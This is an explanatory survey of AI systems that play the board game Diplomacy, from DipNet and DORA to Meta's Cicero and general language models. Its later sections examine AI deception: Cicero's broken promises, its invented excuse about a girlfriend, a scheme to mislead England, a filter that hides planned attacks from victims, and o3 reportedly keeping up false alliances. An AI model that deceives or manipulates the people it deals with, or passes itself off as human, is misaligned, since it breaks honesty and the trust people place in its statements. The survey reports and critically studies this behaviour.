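Bob and Carol have a reason to stop Alice under either system. Under draw-size scoring, Carol gains nothing from more centres once Alice can't win. She also risks being eliminated, because a two-way draw would give Alice and Bob half each instead of a third.

Under sum-of-squares scoring, Carol does better by taking centres from Alice, the leader, than from Bob, because a larger player's square shrinks more when it loses a centre. Bob gains 1.5 points from Carol's attack on Alice without acting himself, so Bob and Carol may each wait for the other to attack.

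The scoring also affects who can become a kingmaker. Suppose two players have 17 and 16 centres and a third has one. If they draw, the player with one centre gets a third of the points for a win under draw-size scoring, but only 1/546, less than 0.2 per cent, under sum-of-squares scoring. Under sum-of-squares scoring, that player therefore has almost nothing to lose by letting the leader win. Most tests of no-press programs use this system.

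### DipNet and SearchBot

A unit has 26 valid orders on average, and a player with many units often has more than 10²⁰ combinations to choose from, so a program can't list them all. Paquette and colleagues trained a neural network called DipNet on 156,468 human games to predict people's orders. Most of the games were played with negotiation, but the messages weren't in the data. The network takes in the board and the previous orders, then chooses orders one unit at a time. When it had the player's real orders for the earlier units, it predicted the next one correctly 61.3 per cent of the time. It got a player's complete set of orders right 23.5 per cent of the time.

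Imitation was enough to beat older programs. DipNet won 97.8 per cent of games when it played alone against six copies of an older program called GreedyBot. Paquette and colleagues also trained DipNet further through self-play, but *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes the result as a breakdown in cooperation.

SearchBot, Gray and colleagues' program, looks ahead before it moves. It starts from an improved imitation network, trained only on the orders of players with above-average ratings. On each turn, this network suggests a limited number of likely actions (full sets of orders) for every power. SearchBot simulates combinations of these actions, assumes that everybody plays like the imitation network for the next two or three rounds of moves, and estimates the final scores. It then approximates an equilibrium for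 the current turn using regret matching, which turns regrets into probabilities as in the poker example, and plays its own part of that equilibrium.

Gray and colleagues entered SearchBot anonymously in 116 games on webdiplomacy.net. Its average score was 26.6 per cent, with a standard error of 3.2, compared with 14.3 per cent for an equal share among seven players. It ranked 17th of 901 players. Its makers fixed bugs and updated the network during the three months of testing.

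The top two finishers of the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention were also invited to look for weaknesses by playing repeatedly against six copies of the same bot. They averaged 39.1 per cent against six DipNets and only 5.7 per cent against six SearchBots. Against the SearchBots they scored only in the five games they played as France, so the 5.7 per cent figure depends on very few results.

SearchBot was weakest when one power was about to win and the others had to unite against it. It sometimes kept attacking the players it needed as allies. One cause, which Gray and colleagues confirmed in some positions, was that none of the actions SearchBot considered could have prevented the loss. Players have many units late in the game, so a short list of candidate actions covers a smaller share of their options. The network also used only the board and the latest orders as input, which may have made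 it poor at predicting how other players would respond to an attack.

### DORA learns without people

SearchBot depended on human games for its candidate moves and its predictions of how play would continue. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) used no human games in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*. Their program, DORA, starts with random networks and learns by self-play. One network estimates how good a position is, and another proposes actions. On each turn, regret matching finds an approximate equilibrium among the proposed actions, and both networks learn from the result.

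A program that learns this way can miss a good action because its network never proposes it. In one position, Austria had more than four million valid actions, and exactly two of them would drive a dangerous French army out of the Tyrol. DORA looks for such actions by taking one it already rates highly and changing the orders of a few neighbouring units. If the best new version improves the result, DORA adds it to its candidates.

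Bakhtin and colleagues first tried the method in a two-player variant, France against Austria, which has the same map, orders and winning condition. Five leading players of the variant, including the one ranked first, could practise against DORA as much as they liked before playing 26 games against it. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and 73 per cent as France, the harder side. After a correction for luck, its average was 78 per cent.

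In a two-player zero-sum game, an exact version of the method is certain to reach an equilibrium, and any equilibrium is good enough. DORA had not reached one. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program only to beat DORA, and it won 90.5 per cent of the games. DORA could defeat the best human players, but its strategy could still be exploited.

They then trained DORA for the seven-player game. Games took longer and each turn needed more calculation, so they used smaller networks and more approximations, but the method was otherwise the same. They tested it by letting one program play alone against six copies of another:

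| Playing alone | Six opponents | Average score of the lone player (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% (1.5) |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% (0.4) |
| DORA, first training run | DORA, second run | 7.5% (1.0) |
| DORA, second training run | DORA, first run | 3.2% (0.7) |

Every lone player got less than the equal share of 14.3 per cent. This would be impossible in a two-player game, where two programs' scores against each other add up to 100 per cent, so they can't both lose. DORA does not seem to be simply weaker than SearchBot, because six copies of a weaker program should not be able to hold SearchBot to 1.1 per cent. DORA's own 11.0 per cent, which is only about two standard errors below the equal share, might have suggested that it was slightly weaker if we had no other result.

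The last two rows are the best evidence that strength isn't the main cause. The two runs used the same method and network size and differed only in their random numbers, yet each did badly when playing among copies of the other.

### Who attacks and who supports

Bakhtin and colleagues attribute these results to conventions. In a variation on the earlier attack on Burgundy, Alice owns the army in Paris and Bob owns the one in Marseille. Both want the German army gone, and either can attack while the other supports.

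| | Bob attacks | Bob supports Alice's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Alice attacks | Both attacks fail | The attack succeeds |
| Alice supports Bob's attack | The attack succeeds | Nobody moves |

"Paris attacks" and "Marseille attacks" both work as conventions. If Alice and Bob follow the same one, they succeed every time. If each tosses a coin, they succeed half the time. If Alice learned "Paris attacks" and Bob learned "Marseille attacks", both armies attack every time and neither gets in.

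A full game contains many such choices, including which neighbour to attack and when to stop fighting over a province. Copies of one program have learned to make these choices the same way. A newcomer may make moves that are just as good in themselves, but it supports attacks that the copies never make, and nobody supports its own attacks. The six copies therefore behave like a coalition against the newcomer, although they have no agreement and can't tell which player it is.

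When SearchBot plays against six DORAs, it gets 1.1 per cent, about 13 percentage points less than an equal share, while each DORA gains only about 2 points.

More training can make the mismatch worse. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a program that began with human games and continued with self-play. Playing alone against six SearchBots, it scored 36.3 per cent after 50,000 training updates but only 28.4 per cent after 300,000. In both cases, its candidate actions during training came from a fixed model that imitated people. A version in which self-play could also change the candidates did worse, scoring 20.5 per cent after 100,000 updates, compared with 34.3 per cent for the version with fixed candidates.

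Bakhtin and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that seven-player Diplomacy has several incompatible equilibria. Nobody has computed an equilibrium of the full game, and DORA was not close to one even in the two-player version. Another possible explanation for the scores is that DORA's different training runs settled on strategies that work well among copies of the same agent but are not exact equilibria.

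Mismatched conventions matter less in poker, where Pluribus succeeded, because a player can win a pot without another player's matching bet.

### Staying close to human play

If people already share conventions, a program can learn them from human games. Pure imitation also copies people's mistakes, however, while an unrestricted search tends to drift away from their customs. Jacob and colleagues combined the two in an algorithm called piKL. It searches for moves that score well and subtracts a penalty for playing differently from people. Each player in the search tries to maximise

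u(π) − λ D(π, τ).

Here π is the player's strategy, meaning the probability it gives to each action, and u(π) is its expected score given what the others do. The human strategy τ comes from a network trained by imitation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(π, τ) = sum over all actions a of π(a) × log[π(a) ÷ τ(a)].

The divergence is zero if the program plays exactly as people do. If it always chooses an action that people choose one time in ten, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. For an action that people choose one time in a thousand, it is about 6.9.

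The weight λ sets how much this difference costs. If the other players' strategies stay fixed, the best strategy gives each action a probability proportional to

τ(a) × e^(u(a)/λ).

Suppose people choose action A 90 per cent of the time and action B the other 10 per cent, but B would bring 25 per cent of the win and A only 20 per cent.

| λ | Probability of choosing B |
|---|---|
| extremely large | 10% |
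| 0.1 | 15.5% |
| 0.01 | 94.3% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% |

A large λ therefore gives plain imitation, and a λ of zero gives ordinary search. If A and B are equally good, the program chooses them 90 and 10 per cent of the time, as people do, for any λ above zero. This matters most for conventions, because the best choice of who should attack Burgundy, for example, may simply be the one the other player expects. If people usually attack from Paris, the search starts by giving that attack a high probability. Supporting from Marseille then scores well, which raises the score of attacking from Paris.

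Jacob and colleagues tested different values of λ, the weight on the penalty, in no-press Diplomacy. With λ at 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation network did. Playing alone against six copies of that network, it scored 1.4 times what another copy would have scored in its place. With λ at 0.001, it performed about 5 per cent better than search without the penalty and predicted human orders more accurately. DORA's most likely order matched the human one only 29.1 per cent of the time.

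The gain in strength was smaller in games among eight different programs, where piKL with λ at 0.001 averaged 32.9 per cent and a similar search without the penalty averaged 31.3. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7, so the difference could be partly luck.

### Diplodocus

SearchBot and the first piKL program searched only during play. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues used the penalised search in self-play, so their program, Diplodocus, learned how good a position is when all the players continue in a strong but fairly human way.

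People differ in how closely they follow custom, so Diplodocus draws each player's λ at random. During a game, the values usually range from 0.0001 to 0.1. Diplodocus chooses its own orders with the lowest value, which leaves it almost free to pick the best reply to opponents it models as playing somewhat like people.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions, High and Low, trained with different values of λ, in a tournament with 62 human participants. They also entered DORA and BRBot, a program trained to play as well as possible against pure imitations of people. Each of the four programs played 50 games, each against six people. The people knew that one player was a program but not which one, and the organisers paid them by the hour to remove a motive for collusion.

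| Player | Rank among 43 with at least five games | Average score (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% (4) |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 25% (6) |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% (4) |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% (4) |
| DORA | 32 | 13% (3) |

The ranking uses Elo ratings, which adjust for the opponents' strength and for which power each player had. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the standard errors are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. The scores do support the claim that Diplodocus plays at the level of experts in this group.

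DORA's 13 per cent is close to an equal share. It had beaten the best players in the two-player variant, but its conventions limited it to an ordinary result among people. BRBot did almost as well as Diplodocus in these games. The difference was clearer in a larger set of games among programs, in which the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29 and 28 per cent, BRBot 18 and DORA 13.

Three expert players also judged the tournament games without knowing which program was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, and all three chose a version of it as the program they would most like to cooperate with. Diplomacy players choose their partners, so a program that is easy to work with has an advantage.

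### DipLLM and Cicero's move engine

Later programs kept the human anchor but changed the kind of network. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a general language model to choose orders. They had DipNet play games, used piKL to estimate the value of its possible actions, and trained the model to prefer the better ones. The model writes orders one unit at a time, taking into account those it has already written.

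This division of the task greatly improved the language model's score. Playing alone against six DipNets, the model scored 0.2 per cent without special training and 0.8 per cent with it when it wrote all its orders at once. When it chose one order at a time, it scored 9.9 per cent without the training and 29.4 per cent with it.

Xu and colleagues compared DipLLM with Cicero, a 2022 program that also negotiates in natural language, but used only the part of Cicero that chooses moves. In a pool of five programs, DipLLM averaged 23.0 per cent and Cicero's move engine 20.8, while none of the other three reached 7. DipLLM's lead may therefore come partly from doing better against weak opponents.

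None of the programs in the pool searched during play, although Cicero normally does. In a separate test, one copy of DipLLM played against six copies of Cicero that did search, and still won more than one game in seven. Xu and colleagues say that DipLLM needed only 1.5 per cent of Cicero's training data, but they had to estimate how much Cicero used from its hardware use.

### One program against six copies

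Many of these results come from games between one program and six copies of another. The format is simple, and an equal share, one-seventh, is a natural baseline. Jacob and colleagues point out that it tests whether a single newcomer can succeed among players who all play the same way. A program might pass that test and still do badly against a mix of different opponents.

A ranking from such games can depend on which six opponents are used. Gray and colleagues compared SearchBot with an earlier program, also called BRBot, that chooses the best reply to their imitation network. BRBot is designed for opponents that play like that network, and against six copies of it, BRBot scored 69.3 per cent and SearchBot 52.7. SearchBot did better when the two programs met, scoring 17.2 per cent alone against six BRBots, while BRBot scored 11.1 per cent alone against six SearchBots.

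A low score in this format may mean that the lone program plays badly or that it has learned different conventions from the other six. Reversing the seats helps to separate the two explanations, as it did with DORA. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) reports results both ways for a range of self-play methods. The programs trained with these methods scored between 13.2 and 27.3 per cent alone against six DipNets, while DipNet never scored more than 4.0 per cent alone against six of them. The weakest of these programs looked no better than DipNet when it played alone, but far better when DipNet was the lone player.

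Jacob and colleagues used a mixed pool so that a program would have to deal with several styles of play in one game, but the results depend on which programs the researchers include. A program that follows human conventions does well in a pool with many programs that imitate people, but would do badly in a pool of DORAs. Tournaments with people avoid this problem but produce far fewer games, which is why the standard errors for Diplodocus are so large.

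Averaging the scores of the six copies also hides kingmaking. Suppose the lone program, when it can't win, regularly lets France win instead of England. Its own score and the copies' average are the same either way, so the test doesn't show that the program decided who won.

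## Cicero and Diplomacy played in natural language

In full-press Diplomacy, players may discuss anything in private, but their agreements are not binding. A program playing it has to find partners, agree on exact orders with them and judge which of their promises to believe.

Self-play alone can't teach a program to do this with people, for the same reason as in no-press Diplomacy. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues note in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that in earlier negotiation experiments, programs trained that way did well at their task but used a language that people couldn't interpret. Cicero, the program they built at Meta, combines a planner based on piKL with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters, small even for 2022. The language model learned from 12.9 million messages in 40,408 human games. The planner decides what Cicero will do, and the language model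 writes messages to match.

### One turn

In one of the paper's examples, Cicero plays France and is stuck in a fight with England that harms both. It has just written to England suggesting they stop, so that England can deal with Russia and France with Italy.

Cicero starts each round of planning by predicting everyone's orders. A network trained on human games uses the board, past orders and conversations to estimate how likely each player is to choose each action. It would be easy to fool if Cicero relied on it alone. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which Cicero played England. The network first estimated a probability of about 94 per cent that England would ship an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to ship the army to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the network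 now gave Belgium a probability of 85 per cent. Brown and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat such thanks as a sign of a real agreement because people seldom send them without one.

To guard against this, Cicero passes the predictions to the piKL search, which weighs what people usually do after such a conversation against what would benefit them. It runs a separate search for each pairing of itself with another player, using only the messages those two have exchanged, because England, for example, hasn't seen what France wrote to Germany.

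Two opponents may have made a plan in private, as Alice and Bob did with their secret coin, so Cicero can't rely on predicting each player's orders separately. It draws 1,000 combinations of the other players' orders and gives more weight to those that players tend to choose together when they can talk in private.

The researchers also trained Cicero's estimates of future scores to allow for such coordination. Against six programs that coordinated their orders, a version with these estimates averaged 55 per cent, while one that assumed independent play averaged 47. Among programs that played independently, the version that allowed for coordination did worse, averaging 22 per cent to the other's 26.

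Cicero then chooses for itself the action a that maximises

u(a) + λ log τ(a).

Here u(a) is the expected score against the predicted orders, as a share of a win, and τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose a after the same conversation. The weight λ is 0.003. Suppose Cicero has agreed to withdraw, and people who have written such messages withdraw 90 per cent of the time and attack 1 per cent of the time. The second term favours withdrawing by 0.003 × log 90, or about 0.0135. Cicero will attack anyway if that raises its expected score by more than 1.35 per cent of a win, roughly a tenth of an equal share. The network that estimates these scores doesn't receive messages, so its estimates don't reflect any promise Cicero would be breaking.

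Next, Cicero picks the action it would like England to take. It chooses the one that is best for Cicero among those that England is reasonably likely to choose and that a person might propose in this conversation. Bakhtin and colleagues call this action and Cicero's own planned action an intent. The language model writes a message to fit the intent, such as a proposal that both fleets leave.

To train the model this way, the researchers had to label human messages with the orders they referred to. The orders players actually gave would have been poor labels, because players lie and change their plans. The researchers instead trained another model to infer the orders, leaving out the 5 per cent of turns that looked most deceptive. They found those turns by estimating how likely a player was to receive a complaint on the next turn, such as "you lied to me last turn".

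Several filters then check the drafts. In the games against people, 16 classifiers together rejected 53 per cent of them as nonsense. Another filter rejects drafts that would make Cicero's intended orders seem less likely. A third, used when the choice of message matters a good deal, estimates how each of eight drafts would change the recipient's orders and discards the three worst for Cicero. Its main purpose is to stop Cicero from telling a victim where it is about to attack.

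Cicero plans again whenever it sends or receives a message. In the example, its plan depends on how England replies:

| England's reply | Cicero's new plan |
|---|---|
| Agrees to leave the English Channel if France's fleet goes back to the Atlantic | It predicts with 85 per cent probability that England will leave. It withdraws its fleet and starts to move its armies away from the coast. |
| Refuses, because France has been fighting all game and might attack again | It predicts an English attack with about 90 per cent probability. It keeps its armies on the coast and attacks Edinburgh with its fleet. |
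| Agrees, but only if France also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland | It withdraws its fleet but keeps the armies in place, because moving them would leave it too exposed. |

When the time for negotiation runs out, Cicero plays its latest plan.

### Forty games against people

Bakhtin and colleagues entered Cicero in an online league on webDiplomacy.net between August and October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. Games without a winner by the end of game year 1908 were scored by sum of squares. Over 40 games and 72 hours of play, Cicero sent 5,277 messages and played against 82 people.

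Cicero's average score was 25.8 per cent. Its six opponents shared the remaining 74.2 per cent, an average of 12.4 each, so Cicero scored more than twice as much as they did. It scored 1.8 times an equal share, which would be 14.3 per cent. Diplodocus's averages over 50 games had a standard error of about 4 points. If Cicero's scores varied as much, the standard error of its average would be about 4.5 points, so it was very probably better than the average player in the league.

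Cicero ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played at least five. The only one of those 19 to rank higher had an average score of 35.1 per cent over 11 games. By average score alone, Cicero came 10th of 83, but six of the nine people above it had played only once.

The website tells its users that it takes part in AI research and that some kinds of game allow programs to play. Players couldn't see each other's usernames, and the researchers didn't tell them until after the experiment that a program had been in their games. One player mentioned after a game that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but no message during the games suggested that anyone believed this.

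Brown and colleagues say they kept Cicero's presence secret to see whether it could pass as a person, and because they expected players who knew about it to favour it or turn against it. In an earlier experiment without messages, several people said they had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. The league therefore shows how Cicero does when the other six players have no reason to single it out. If they had known which player was the program, they could have formed a coalition against it.

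### What conversation added

Cicero's planner was strong without any messages, so a high score doesn't show that Cicero was good at making alliances. Brown and colleagues tried to measure how much conversation contributed by counting coordinated supports in the league games, which are supports between Cicero and another player for a move that took place. They compared Cicero's final orders with those it had planned before anyone wrote a message that turn, and with the orders Diplodocus would have given in the same positions.

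| Orders | Coordinated supports per game |
|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High, which ignores messages | 1.6 |
| Cicero, before the turn's conversation | 2.1 |
| Cicero, final orders | 2.6 |
| The human players | 3.5 |

Cicero coordinated with other players a quarter more often after conversation, but people still coordinated about a third more often than Cicero did. The comparison of Cicero's orders before and after conversation probably overstates the gain a little, because the other players' orders stayed fixed. They had chosen those orders after talking to Cicero, so Cicero's earlier orders were less likely to match them.

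In games among programs, sending more messages could greatly raise Cicero's score, even though their content hardly mattered. Against six programs that imitated people, Cicero scored 32.0 per cent with its usual settings, 13.7 per cent when it sent no messages, and 50.4 per cent with settings that made it send about four times as many as usual. A version that wrote messages without intents or filters did at least as well as the full program. Brown and colleagues explain that people write many friendly messages to players they are cooperating with, so the programs that imitated them responded to many friendly messages by cooperating.

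Copies of Cicero were harder to influence this way. Against six of them, the version that sent messages scored 15.7 per cent, barely above an equal share. A version that neither sent nor read messages scored 10.5 per cent, so being left out of the conversation did lower its score.

Cicero's planner evaluates messages only by their effect on the current turn's orders. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't model how a message might affect Cicero's relationship with a player over the rest of the game. Earlier messages do affect the planner's predictions, so a long friendly exchange can lead it to predict support. But it can't choose to give up a small gain now to keep an ally for later.

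### Tactics or communication

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) first had copies of Cicero play 180 games against each other. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages and the other four were silent. The three used ordinary language in 60 games. In another 60, only their messages about game actions got through, and in the last 60 they sent random messages from old games.

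The kind of message made little difference. Messages about game actions gave the best results, but only by 0.2 supply centres over random messages (95 per cent interval −0.5 to 0.9). By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. The interval still allows for an effect of nearly one centre. Copies of one program also have less need to talk than unfamiliar players do, because they already share conventions.

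In the second part of the study, two to four people played in each of 24 games, and copies of Cicero filled the remaining seats. The human players knew that programs were taking part. Before each negotiation, they entered the orders they would give if nobody talked. They also marked which of their own messages were lies and which messages they received seemed to be lies.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if it had played only as well as the people. It also did better than people with each of the seven powers. The gap was large for Austria, where it finished with an average of 7.9 centres and people with 1.0, but small for Italy, where the averages were 4.1 and 3.9. Some of its advantage may have come from having several copies in each game, because the copies could coordinate more easily with each other than with people.

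Wongkamjan and colleagues counted a message as persuasive if it suggested an order that the recipient hadn't planned and then gave. People and Cicero tried this in about 8 per cent of their messages, with different success:

| Sender | Success with people | Success with Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| People | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at changing another person's orders. Cicero was also harder to persuade, which may have protected it from bad proposals but made it a less flexible partner. The measure of persuasion depends on software that translates messages into orders. In a sample checked by experts, 81 per cent of the cases it flagged were real, and it found 72 per cent of the real cases.

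These players could also tell which player was the program, which the people in Meta's league apparently couldn't. On a scale where 1 means perfect identification, they scored 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end. They marked about 5 per cent of their messages to Cicero as lies (273 messages), compared with about 2 per cent of their messages to other people (45 messages). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied to Cicero more because they believed it wouldn't hold a grudge.

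Jonathan May, who co-wrote the study, goes further than the evidence when he calls Cicero's talk "garbage" that repeats what Diplomacy players have said before and doesn't reflect what Cicero is doing (USC Viterbi, *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, 2024). Cicero's messages did little to win people over to its plan, but they usually matched it. In Meta's own tests, experts judged 117 of 126 unfiltered messages consistent with the plan.

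### Whether Cicero lied

Meta's claims about Cicero mostly concern whether its messages were honest when it sent them. A player who promises peace while planning to attack is lying, but one who intends to keep the peace and later abandons it for a better plan has broken a promise without lying.

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, one of its makers, went further in a statement quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, saying that Cicero never intentionally backstabs, since all its messages match its current plans, but that its plans sometimes change. The team chose this design partly for strategic reasons. The team's Reddit account, MetaAI_Official, explained that the best players lie very rarely, because lying destroys the trust they have built.

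By Meta's own figures, the claim about "all" messages is too strong. Nine of the 126 unfiltered messages didn't fit the plan, and on another test set the filter for such contradictions caught 13 of 20. Promises about later turns are also less reliable than promises about the current one. The planner chooses only the current turn's orders, and an imitation model predicts what might follow, so a promise about next year may not match anything Cicero has planned.

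In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues reviewed Meta's game records and concluded that Cicero was "an expert liar", citing different kinds of examples.

In one game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia after the two had agreed not to attack each other. In another, it played France and agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, but soon proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. Cicero broke its promise in both games, but neither game shows that it was planning the attack when it made the agreement, so both fit Lewis's description of a program that changes its mind. Even if that description is right, an ally can't be sure that Cicero will keep an agreement. Cicero could have warned England that the plan had changed, but a filter meant to keep attacks secret makes such a warning unlikely.

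When Russia asked Cicero why it had attacked, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first. This may not have been the real reason. Bakhtin and colleagues say that intents gave them little control over how Cicero explains its actions, so the language model may just have written the sort of excuse people give.

A third example was false when Cicero sent it, so a change of plan cannot explain it. After Cicero's computers had been down for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. But the planner chooses only orders, and there is no evidence that it chose this lie to gain an advantage. The language model invented details about a personal life because players in the training games talked about theirs. Cicero's makers knew this and had blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce it. Park and colleagues reply that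 the answer may still have helped Cicero by making it seem human. Cicero's makers had wanted it to pass as human, so the design of the experiment is partly responsible for that false impression.

The best evidence that Cicero lied about the game itself comes from a match in which it played France. According to The Conversation's *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, Cicero proposed a plan to Germany to trick England. After they agreed to invade the North Sea, Cicero promised to defend England if anybody invaded it. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero hadn't simply changed its mind, because it made the promise to England after the plan with Germany.

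The order of the messages rules out the simplest innocent explanation. For the promise to be honest, Cicero would have had to drop the plan with Germany, write to England and then take up the plan again. This is possible because Cicero planned again after every message, but such a convenient sequence is unlikely. Another possible cause is delay. A separate machine handled each conversation and kept writing when a message arrived from someone else, so what Cicero told England could be out of date. But a message took only 10 to 30 seconds to write, which is too short a delay to explain the whole scheme.

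The language model may also have produced the promise without a matching plan. The promise was conditional, about what France would do if somebody invaded, whereas an intent contains definite orders. The model had learned from people, who often write reassuring messages when they are about to attack a neighbour. Cicero's records of the orders it intended when it wrote to England could show whether it was already planning the attack.

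Cicero's filter compares eight draft messages by their effect on Cicero's score, without checking whether they are true. If a reassuring draft keeps England's fleet away and a frank one doesn't, the filter is more likely to discard the frank one, even though nothing in Cicero's planner searches for false statements. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classifies Cicero as deceptive partly because of this filter. The paper's definition of deception depends on what a system leads others to accept, whatever its makers intended.

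Park and colleagues also define deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, a definition that doesn't require intentions. They add that an honest commitment must be sincere when made and kept afterwards. By that standard, Cicero's broken promises count against it even if every message was sincere. In a 2024 statement to the news agency AFP, which SpaceDaily published, Meta did not contest the claims about deception and said that Cicero was purely a research project.

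The examples don't show how often Cicero misled people. Wongkamjan and colleagues used software to look for messages in which a player committed to an order and then didn't give it. It flagged 0.76 per cent of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5 per cent of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the flagged cases in their expert check were real, and the software couldn't recognise a false offer of alliance that named no particular order. Still, the figures don't support the idea that Cicero broke its word more often than people did.

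Human players, however, marked 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages as lies, twice the rate for messages from other people, and they were poor judges of both. Of the 2,276 messages that people sent each other, they correctly identified only five as lies. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) tries to help by using Cicero's own estimates of future scores to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive.

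## Language models in games of alliance and betrayal

Cicero needed a separate planner and training on millions of messages from human games to negotiate in Diplomacy. Since 2025, general-purpose language models have played the game without special training. They read a description of the position, write messages to the other players and choose their own orders. Researchers and hobbyists have also had them play games in which the players vote each other out, betray their allies to survive or belong to secret teams.

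### Diplomacy from a written description

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, present a harness, software that lets any language model play Diplomacy. For each of the model's units, the harness describes the surrounding provinces, the nearest enemy units and the nearest supply centres the model doesn't yet control. It also gives the model a private diary and a record of its relationship with every other power, rated on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. If the model writes an invalid order, the harness prompts it again before making the unit hold its position. With this help, a model with 24 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, can finish a game for about $1.

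To compare models, Duffy and colleagues had each one play France in 20 games of Diplomacy against six copies of Devstral-Small. The games ended in 1925 at the latest. A surviving player scores 25 points, the number of years from 1900 to 1925, plus one for each supply centre. A winner also gets one point for each year left before 1925. A player with ten centres in 1925 scores 35, while one that wins in 1920 with 18 centres scores 48.

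OpenAI's o3 had the highest average, 41.2, followed by Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 with 40.6. The lowest of the 12 published scores was 29.4, for a model with 12 billion parameters. Larger models generally did better. However, the six highest scores, from 38.1 to 41.2, are too close to rank because the top two have margins of error of 3.1 and 3.7 points.

The six opponents were also weak, and a style that beats them may fail against stronger ones. Duffy and colleagues note that Kimi K2 dominated weak opponents with aggressive play but became much more restrained against stronger ones.

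The models reacted to a growing power much as people do. Every model except Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 rated its relationships with the others as worse when it held more supply centres. o3 stayed on good terms with its neighbours even when it had a large army. Duffy and colleagues suspected that this was holding it back, because it hesitated to take territory from its allies, so they had o3 and Kimi K2 play without messages. o3's lead grew from 0.65 points to 3.1.

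The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The reported p-values for the two leads, 0.79 and 0.021, imply standard errors of about 2.4 and 1.3 points. The lead grew by about 2.5 points, with a standard error of about 2.8, so the growth could easily be chance.

### The schemer and the pacifist

Duffy had introduced the project publicly in June 2025 with games streamed by the media company Every. According to Every's *AI Diplomacy*, 18 models took part, seven at a time, and each could send up to five messages per negotiation phase, privately or to everyone.

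On Product Hunt, the makers of *AI Diplomacy* describe o3 as a master manipulator that lied and backstabbed its way to victory, and say that Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone even when it was losing. Xataka On reports that o3 kept up false alliances for more than 40 turns and told different players different versions of events.

Such stories show that a model can behave this way in a game, but not how often. Duffy and colleagues later counted broken promises, but only for four models, which did not include o3 or Claude.

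### Which promises the models broke

For this count, Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to find promises in France's messages and check whether France's next orders kept them. They sorted the promises into four types and analysed eight games per model. The table gives the share of each type that the model broke.

| Model playing France | Not to attack | Not to interfere | To attack together | To support a unit |
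|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Overall, Gemini broke the smallest share of its promises, 35.2 per cent, and Kimi K2 the largest, 51.2 per cent. Kimi K2 also made riskier promises, since almost half were about joint attacks, compared with a quarter of Gemini's. But this explains little of the gap. If Kimi K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini and still broken each type as often as it did, it would have broken about 48 per cent.

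All four models broke promises of joint attacks and support far more often than the other two types. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models had some understanding of the strategic disadvantages of keeping a promise, and broke the promises that would have limited their freedom most. A simpler explanation is that a player can keep a promise not to attack by doing nothing, whereas a promise of support requires one exact order, and the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise. The game rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid, and support orders were a particular problem, so some models may have meant to help an ally but got the order wrong.

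The judge was also imperfect. When Duffy and colleagues had three versions of it assess the same 50 messages, the versions agreed 84 per cent of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. The figures measure how far an ally could rely on these models, but not how often a model was lying when it made a promise, which was also a difficulty with Cicero.

### What the instructions change

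Many models were too passive at first. With the original instructions, 58.9 per cent of Mistral-Small's orders were holds, which keep a unit where it is. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions three times, making them more aggressive each time. In the last version, they told the model that holding meant a win rate of zero and called its units conquistadors. Mistral-Small's holds fell to 24.1 per cent of its orders. Devstral-Small, playing France, won 3 of 10 games with the original instructions and 9 of 10 with the new ones. A difference that large would arise by chance only about one time in fifty.

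The comparison between models used the plain instructions, so this doesn't invalidate the scores. But it does mean that any description of a model as peaceful or treacherous, including the reputations of o3 and Claude, applies to the model together with its instructions.

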